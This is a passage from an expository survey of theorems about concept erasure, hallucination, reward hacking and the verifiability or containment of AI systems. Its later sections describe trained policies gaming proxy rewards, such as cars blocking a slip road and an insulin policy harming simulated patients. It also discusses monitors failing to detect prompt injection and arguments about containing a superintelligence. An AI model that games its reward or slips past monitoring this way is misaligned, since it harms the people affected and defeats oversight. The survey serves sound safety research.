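0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.1w₃ = 0.1w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.6w₃

which simplifies to w₁ = w₃. As this is true of every label, the eraser has to treat representations 1 and 3 identically. All that can survive is whether the representation was number 2, which is worth 0.88 bits.

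The original representation held 1.58 bits, of which only 0.29 were about the group. Erasing those 0.29 bits removes 0.70 bits in total. In the earlier examples, the eraser could relabel each representation according to the group it came from. Here representation 1 might come from either group, so no single relabelling works for both. If there were only two representations, and their probabilities differed between the groups, the same calculation would merge them and no information would survive. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, note that keeping some information with no leakage is possible in general only with more than two values.

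Real representations are more like the last example. Saillenfest (2026) says in *MUtE* that high-dimensional representations "inevitably exhibit overlapping supports", meaning that some representations occur in more than one group. MUtE is an erasure method that applies a different reversible transformation to each group's representations so that they all end up with the same bell-shaped distribution. Choosing the right transformation requires knowing the group, so Saillenfest's theory assumes a perfect predictor, which can always tell the group from the representation.

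A perfect predictor can exist only if the groups do not overlap, so a theory that relies on one still assumes they don't. This conflicts with the theory's other assumption that each group's representations can occur anywhere in the space. Saillenfest presents the perfect predictor as an idealisation and does not assume it when describing the practical method. The real predictor makes mistakes and sends some representations through the wrong transformation, so the two groups' representations never match exactly.

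### Allowing a small leak

Perfect erasure may be more than a developer needs. The *erasure funnel* is a curve that shows the smallest possible leak, I(Z;A), for each amount u of information that the developer wants to keep. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) studied it as the "privacy funnel" in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*. The exact curve is hard to calculate, but it always lies between two limits:

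max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ smallest leak ≤ u × I(A;X)/H(X).

The lower limit comes from the same identity as the bound. The upper limit comes from a crude method that reveals the full representation some of the time and nothing otherwise, so the amount of information it leaks about the concept is proportional to the amount it keeps about the representation.

With the eight representations, an eraser that keeps 2.5 bits must leak between 0.5 and 0.83 bits. It can limit the leak to 0.5 bits by revealing the full representation half the time and the erased label the other half. With the three shared representations, the lower limit suggests that 1.30 bits can survive without a leak. Revealing the full representation 59 per cent of the time and the merged version otherwise keeps 1.30 bits but leaks 0.17 bits.

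These figures are averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. In the example with eight representations, a method could publish the full representation of 5 per cent of people and nothing about the rest. It would leak only 0.05 bits on average, but it would reveal the gender of everyone in that 5 per cent. Asoodeh and Calmon recommend measures that are easier to interpret, such as the chance of guessing the attribute correctly. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its guarantee covers every individual.

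### Erasing only what linear classifiers can use

Most work on concept erasure has pursued the easier goal of hiding the attribute from linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a representation by a weight and add up the results. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved this version with a method called LEACE. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than ignoring the representation if and only if every group has the same average representation. Performance here is measured by convex losses, a family of error measures that includes the usual ones for training classifiers.

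One direction of the proof is simple. If the loss is convex, replacing each person's representation with their group's average never increases a linear classifier's loss. If the group averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same input for everyone, so it can do no better than a constant answer.

An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible mean squared change. Its formula is

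r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the representations. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original representation. Nobody has to train anything, and it ran about 100 times faster than the best competing method.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of short biographies from the early language model BERT. Linear classifiers could then only guess the subject's gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted the subject's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy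 rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap widened to 15.8 points. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because making the average representation the same for women and men does not guarantee equal error rates.

Other classifiers can also recover a lot of information about the group when the averages are equal. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points. In a simple version, each representation is a pair of numbers (x, y), and both groups have an average of (0, 0). A classifier with four possible answers calculates a linear score for each answer and picks the one with the highest score.

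| Representation | Group | x + y | −x + y | −x − y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | **2** | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0 | **2** | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −2 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0 | −2 | 0 | **2** |

Each score has the same average in both groups, but which score is highest identifies the point, and therefore the group. Picking the highest score is a nonlinear operation, even though each score is linear. Even a single score reveals something about the group, since a rule that assigns a point to group A whenever x + y is above 1 gets three of the four points right. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers convex losses rather than accuracy.

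Earlier papers, including some by Ravfogel and Goldberg, had suggested that a later linear layer could not recover a concept after linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this holds for classifiers with two possible answers, under a simplifying assumption about the form of their confidence scores, but it can fail when there are more answers. After applying another linear erasure method to BERT's representations of biographies, they found classifiers with four to eight possible answers that recovered gender almost completely.

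They had trained those classifiers specifically to expose gender. When they tested ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions, the leaks were small. Linear erasure may therefore be enough for a developer who controls how the representations are used afterwards. It is much weaker protection if the developer publishes them, because anyone can then train a different classifier.

Belrose and colleagues say they chose the linear goal because it is simple and tractable; no theorem forced researchers to settle for it. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier, without destroying other information, is computationally intractable unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. They argue that a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would probably have to find it before removing it. This worst-case argument assumes that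 the encryption is hard to break, and nobody has shown that ordinary language models hide gender this way.

### What nonlinear erasure costs

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost when a concept is erased so that even nonlinear classifiers cannot recover it. Obliviator looks for correlated pairs of smooth functions, one of the representation and one of the attribute. If a rich enough set of functions contains no such pair, the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a small neural network to weaken these correlations while keeping useful information, then repeats the process with new networks. Stopping at different points shows how much accuracy is lost with each further step.

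One experiment used representations of tweets in African-American English or Standard American English, and the dataset treats dialect as a stand-in for race. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The researchers varied how strongly race and mood were linked. In the 80 per cent column below, 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones were in African-American English.

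| Accuracy at predicting race after erasure | 50% (no link) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

The body of the table shows how accurately mood was predicted. When race and mood were unrelated, reducing the accuracy of race prediction to 55 per cent lowered mood accuracy by less than one point. When the link between them was strongest, the same reduction lowered mood accuracy by nearly 15 points, mostly after race accuracy had already fallen to 75 per cent.

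Erasure also removed less useful information from LLaMA and DeepSeek representations than from BERT's. With DeepSeek's representations of the biographies, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions, provided it could use the profession labels during erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a model arranges its information, not only how the attributes are related in the world.

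Their results also cast doubt on earlier claims of nonlinear erasure. When the best earlier methods were applied to representations from a version of BERT trained further for each task, classifiers could still predict the attribute 12 to 14 points above chance. Part of the problem is that researchers usually test erasure by checking whether a newly trained classifier fails. After one incomplete erasure, small neural networks did no better than chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80 per cent accuracy.

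Saillenfest tested MUtE with small neural networks, whose accuracy at predicting the erased concept fell to chance on four collections of text, even though the theory's perfect predictor did not exist. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the information is gone. On the biographies, MUtE reduced accuracy at predicting professions from 80.0 to 70.2 per cent, while two earlier nonlinear methods reduced it to 55.4 and 51.2 per cent.

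Classifiers also come closer to perfect prediction for some attributes than for others. Before erasure, classifiers in Akbari and colleagues' experiments identified gender in 99.4 per cent of the biographies, but race in only about 80 per cent of the tweets in a related dataset.

### When the erased attribute predicts the outcome

A single lost bit can matter a great deal if it was the one a decision depended on. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the resulting errors must be. If a representation reveals nothing about group membership, any classifier that uses only that representation must select the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Call this share s, and let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' base rates. A classifier that selects a share s of a group with base rate p must misclassify at least |p − s| of its members.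 The two groups' error rates therefore satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − s| + |p₁ − s| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

With any learning method, at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in base rates. This is the minimum error mentioned earlier for COMPAS.

The theorem gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, so a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a minority. Suppose 90 per cent of people belong to a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, and the rest to a group with a base rate of 30 per cent. A classifier could make no mistakes about the majority and wrongly select 20 per cent of the minority, yet have an overall error rate of only 2 per cent.

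Zhao and Gordon (2022) later compared the result to an "uncertainty principle in fairness". Unlike the entropy bound, it directly limits performance on a task, and it explains why erasure should reduce performance more as an attribute becomes a better predictor. But it does not account for all of Obliviator's losses. In the most skewed tweets, if the two groups are equally large, 80 per cent of one group's tweets are happy and 20 per cent of the other's. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 60 percentage points, so average accuracy could still reach 70 per cent. Obliviator reached only 57.8 per cent, without fully erasing race. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing losses to skewed samples, which give a misleading estimate of how race and the representations are related.

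As with the other fairness theorems, some of the "errors" may be corrections if the recorded outcomes are biased. The minimum total error is also lower when erasure is only approximate. If the classifier's selection rates may differ between groups by 5 points, the same argument lowers that minimum by 5 points.

One benefit of group-blind representations, proved by Zhao and Gordon, is that they bring the two groups' error rates closer together when the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups.

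### Removing knowledge from a whole model

Developers may want a model to forget something, such as how to make a dangerous virus, but the entropy bound is of very little use in determining whether they can make it do so. The bound applies to an attribute that has a value for every input, such as the gender of the person in a biography, and to representations with known probabilities. Knowledge of a procedure is stored in the model's parameters and affects many different answers. There is no obvious attribute A whose erasure would amount to forgetting the procedure, so the bound doesn't show that forgetting is impossible or set a minimum on what else the model would lose.

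According to information theory, processing data cannot add information about an attribute of the input. So if one layer's representations contain no information about the attribute, nothing the model computes from them alone can contain any. But the representations must contain none even when taken together. In the example with four points, neither x nor y alone contains any information about the group, but the pair identifies it. Erasing a concept separately from the representation of each word could fail in the same way. The model might also recover the attribute through a route that bypasses the erased layer.

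Belrose and colleagues tried to block such routes by applying LEACE at every layer of several language models, a procedure they called *concept scrubbing*. They worked from the first layer to the last, because changing one layer alters the input to all the later ones. They scrubbed part of speech, such as noun or verb, and then measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode ordinary text, where fewer bits mean better predictions.

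| Treatment | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Erasing random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an earlier linear method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models clearly relied on part of speech. The difference between LEACE and SAL shows that much of the damage can come from the erasure method rather than from losing the concept. Even with LEACE, the Pythia model predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies would.

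Part of speech is an unusually broad concept to erase from a language model, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower ones. They also suggest scrubbing a concept during training, so that the model learns to work without it. The risk is that the model would learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form, which LEACE would not remove.

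## Must language models hallucinate, and must imperfect rewards be gamed?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently (*hallucination*), and systems that pursue an imperfect measure of success sometimes raise it in ways their designers did not want (*reward hacking*). People cite theorems to argue that both are inevitable. The theorems about hallucination assume either that a model must answer every question or that it must match the statistics of its training text, but developers can drop both requirements. In the theorem about rewards, a measure is unsafe if it misranks any two possible ways of behaving, even if training would never lead from one to the other.

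### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. It then uses a *diagonal argument*, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. The argument starts with a list of all the models of some kind and a list of all the questions anyone could ask. The kind can be very broad, as long as a program can generate the list of models.

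| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. If questions have many possible answers, the correct answer to question n can differ from the answers of all the first n models, and each model then errs on infinitely many questions.

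Xu and colleagues start with a list of models and define the truth so that every model on the list gets something wrong. A program that isn't on the list can compute this truth without mistakes. Their proof therefore shows that no model is right in every possible world, much as the weaker no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method does badly on some problem. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, but that also requires the premise that the model cannot get some real questions right.

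Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version of the inevitability result, in which every model hallucinates on the same fixed set of truths. No program can compute those truths, since a model running it would not hallucinate. For example, no program can correctly predict for every program whether it will eventually stop, so a model that must always answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong.

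But infinitely many errors can be very rare. If a model were right about every question of up to 10,000 words and wrong about every longer one, hardly any user would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that if the developer knows roughly how long inputs tend to be, enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as desired. This guarantee is about as remote from practice as the theorem it answers, because it assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related. In the worst case, the data would have to cover nearly everything users are likely to ask.

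Xu and colleagues make two concessions that matter more to developers. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and their most general theorem does not apply to models that consult databases or search engines, as popular chatbots already did. The paper's title has had more influence than these concessions. Suzuki and colleagues cite a journalist's article stating that hallucinations "can't be stopped". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) more usefully recommends that developers aim to reduce and manage hallucinations with outside sources and human checks, which would be good advice even without the theorem.

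### Facts that appear once in the training data

A different theorem gives an error rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) ask how often a model trained on error-free data will invent arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts.

The share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. This is because, if one example is removed at random, that share is the chance that the remaining data lack its fact. A model that imitates its training text must make new claims about that often. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and most possible claims are false. For a person's birthday, for example, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of the model's new claims will be false.

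Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Then δ is the difference between how often the model produces those answers and how often the text it imitates does.

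Suppose 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once and there are 100 million examples. Subtracting the second term (0.5 percentage points) and the third (1.5 points) from 20 per cent shows that the model errs at least 18 per cent of the time, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that errs at most 20.1 per cent of the time, so the bound could not be much higher.

The result depends on δ being small, which is a reasonable assumption for a *base model*, one that has only learned to predict text. Ordinary training tends to shrink δ, because a model with a large δ could predict better by scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down. People who write about birthdays usually know them, and a base model imitates their confidence. Later training can teach the model to answer "I don't know" more often than that phrase appears in the training text, which makes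 δ large and removes the guarantee of errors. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

The bound also does not explain errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or about matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Models do make such errors, but better models can avoid them. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. The theory also defines facts narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is a statement that can occur in the source of the training text, so a true statement that could never occur there would count as a hallucination.

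Kalai and Vempala warned in their first paper against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* lists inevitability as a misconception. Yet in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, Vempala calls hallucinations inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two positions are compatible because the second assumes calibration, which the first proposes to give up.

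### Making it pay to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they could abstain because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

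They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. Let t be the confidence above which the model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6.

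Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results without and then with the safeguard. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

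| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds but also lowered the model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, they used it to choose the better of the two answers rather than to abstain.

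Stating the rule was not enough by itself. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models did worse without the safeguard than if they had never answered, scoring below zero because they were far too confident in their guesses.

A later model had the same weakness. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57 per cent accuracy on a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. But when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten rather than declining to answer. This hallucination rate means it got more than a third of all the questions wrong. Newer models may do better.

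Abstaining makes a model less useful, but theory limits how rarely a model can abstain if it is to avoid errors. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers mathematical statements that a set of axioms either proves or refutes. A program could settle any such statement by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but it would search forever on a statement that the axioms leave open. Imamura shows that no program can always reply, even if "I don't know" counts as a reply, while never being wrong and answering every question that the axioms settle. In practice, a program can give up after an hour and say that it doesn't know, so it misses some answers but makes no errors. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not predict how often real models hallucinate.

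Kalai and Vempala's theorem pointed towards a remedy by identifying calibration to the training text as the source of the errors. The remedy predates the theorem, though. Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and developers were already training models to hallucinate less. Xu and colleagues' theorem was less useful to developers, and it misled people who took it to mean that hallucinations will stay common. There is little sign that it stopped anyone from trying to reduce them.

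### When is a proxy reward safe to improve?

Accuracy on a test is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, and it can rank models in the wrong order. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, so it is the better model for anyone who would rather have no answer than a false one, despite its lower score. This is evidence that a proxy used on deployed models can be gamed, though it does not show that either model learned to game it.

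*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines such reversals precisely. A proxy reward is *hackable* if one policy, or way of acting, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot's only decision is whether to clean the kitchen, and its owner wants a clean kitchen. Only three kinds of proxy reward are possible here. One that rewards cleaning more than not cleaning ranks every policy correctly, including those that clean with some probability. One that rewards cleaning less reverses the ranking, and one that rewards both equally is useless.

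The robot now has two rooms and can take the same two actions in each. A clean kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and a clean bedroom is worth 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean kitchen.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean both rooms | 1 | 3 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean only the bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Clean neither | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen with probability 0.2, never the bedroom | 0.2 | 0.4 |

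Among the first four policies, the proxy gives equal scores to some that differ in true reward, but it never reverses the true order, so it is unhackable. Adding the last policy makes it hackable, because if the robot switches to that policy from cleaning only the bedroom, the proxy rises from 0 to 0.2 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. If a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or value them all equally. This still holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

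The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for every action in every situation, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the average reward under any reward function rises steadily in one direction. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, their points fill a solid region. Unless the two reward functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy within that region raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other.

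A finite set of policies is a set of separate points, so someone can gradually tilt the direction of the true reward until two policies tie, before any pair has switched order. The resulting proxy differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful proxy of this kind exists for every finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, because the argument fails if all the points lie on one line, as they do when the robot has only one decision to make.

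### Does a hackable proxy lead to hacking?

The theorem is about which reversals exist, and training may never encounter them. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite an experiment in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Their definition also counts harmless reversals. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, although no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. The definition also doesn't account for the size of a loss. Even so, they conclude that learned rewards, such as those in RLHF, "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem. They also suggest responses such as restricting the available policies or limiting how hard a system optimises.

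Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) develop the second response in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *base policy* that already behaves acceptably, and require only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated in the situations that policy encounters. They define reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. But cars trained to maximise it learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left the drivers behind them stuck.

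Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the trained policy does each thing by how often the base policy does it, averaging these ratios over the trained policy's behavior, and subtracting 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

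Developers can therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. RLHF has used a similar penalty since about 2020, but it compares the two policies' choices in each situation, not the situations they end up in. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to the base policy's but left patients with dangerous glucose levels.

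The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four tests. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual RLHF penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
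| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy was disastrous in all four tests. With the χ² penalty, training on the proxy beat the base policy every time. But the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually cannot measure. The method also keeps a system close to the base policy. In the pandemic test, the method achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved.

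Skalse and colleagues' theorem usefully showed that searching for a perfectly safe proxy was hopeless without restricting the policies or relaxing the definition. It was only partly responsible for the remedy, since RLHF developers were already limiting how far training could move a model. Researchers have since worked mainly on relaxed versions of the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies to do well under any true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

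*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same approach to systems that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. It proves that some reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It then allows small reversals and calculates how far ahead a system can plan without risking a larger one.

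## Do undecidability and hardness results rule out verifying an AI system?

Since a measurable reward can go wrong, developers might prefer to check the finished system and release it only if they can prove it will never do certain things. Undecidability results show that no program can check this correctly for every system, and hardness results show that some checks would take impractically long. Neither kind of result shows that any particular system is impossible to verify. For today's largest models, the bigger obstacles are that existing tools cannot handle models that large, and that nobody has a precise definition of aligned behaviour to check them against.

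### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. D runs forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". When D receives its own code, H's output about D is wrong either way. Xu and colleagues used the same diagonal argument about hallucination.

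Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no program can decide any non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Questions about the code itself can be easier. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Whether an AI system is safe depends on what it does, so Rice's theorem applies.

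### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that an AI far more intelligent than people will stay contained. In their 2016 preprint, they suppose that a program called Harm can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people, and they derive a contradiction in four steps.

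1. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone.
2. If T stops, the new program runs a procedure called HarmHumans, which harms people.
3. Ask Harm about the new program. It harms people exactly when T stops on I, so the answer reveals whether T stops.
4. No program can reveal that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

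"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies undecidability to a superintelligence by assuming that the system can simulate any program, take input as complex as the state of the world, and harm people.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a very demanding kind of containment, in which the controller must decide before the program runs, block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything prevents all harm but makes the AI useless. The program in the proof is easy to contain once it is running, because an operator can let T run without a time limit and cut the power if the program reaches HarmHumans.

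That works only if the controller can recognise a harmful action, which is easy in the proof but hard in practice. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a finding by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that classifiers meant to detect such attacks did little better than chance when the attacks manipulated the context. This is a serious problem for monitoring, but it is an experimental finding about particular classifiers and does not follow from undecidability.

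The step from programs in general to a superintelligence is also weak. A system that can simulate any program need not behave unpredictably itself. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language can run any program, given enough memory, yet it harms nobody on a computer with no connection to the outside world. The proof applies to a particular superintelligence only if that system would run any program it received and then harm people if the program stopped.

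Publicity for the paper claimed more than the proof showed. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, although the text says only that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. After the press coverage, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which clarifies that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

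### Proving that one system is safe

Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with the busy beaver problem, which is also undecidable. Among simple machines with a given number of states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. In 2016 the five-state record holder was a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show whether about 40 others ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of those cases and proved that the record holder is the five-state busy beaver. People could settle these cases even though no single method works for machines of every size.

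Developers have an easier task in one respect, because they choose which system to build. Programmers routinely write sorting programs and prove that the output is in order for every possible list. They can do this even in languages that can express any program, so some programs in those languages can be checked. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this route for superintelligence, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that their theorem does not support.

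A checker can also avoid errors by sometimes answering "unknown". Compilers for many programming languages work this way. They reject any program that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some harmless programs, and the programmer rewrites the rejected program. A developer could likewise refuse to release any AI system that the checker had not certified, but some safe systems would then never reach users. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that every fixed checker that never wrongly certifies a system must fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases that comply with the policy. The proof does not establish whether those cases include the systems people want to use.

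Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, but point out that designers can build infinitely many provably aligned ones from a finite set of proven operations. They recommend building only systems that people can check and that are guaranteed to stop.

Knowing that a program always stops is not enough to decide whether it is safe. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and output "harm" if T has stopped by then and "safe" otherwise. This program always stops, but deciding whether it ever outputs "harm" means deciding whether T stops, which no algorithm can do for every T. A fixed time limit does help. A program that must stop within a thousand steps can read only a limited amount of input, so a checker could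 try every possibility.

Building from proven operations is the stronger part of the proposal, provided the proof also covers combinations of them. Encrypting a file is harmless if someone keeps the key, and deleting a key is harmless if nothing depends on it, but encrypting a file and then deleting its key makes the file unrecoverable.

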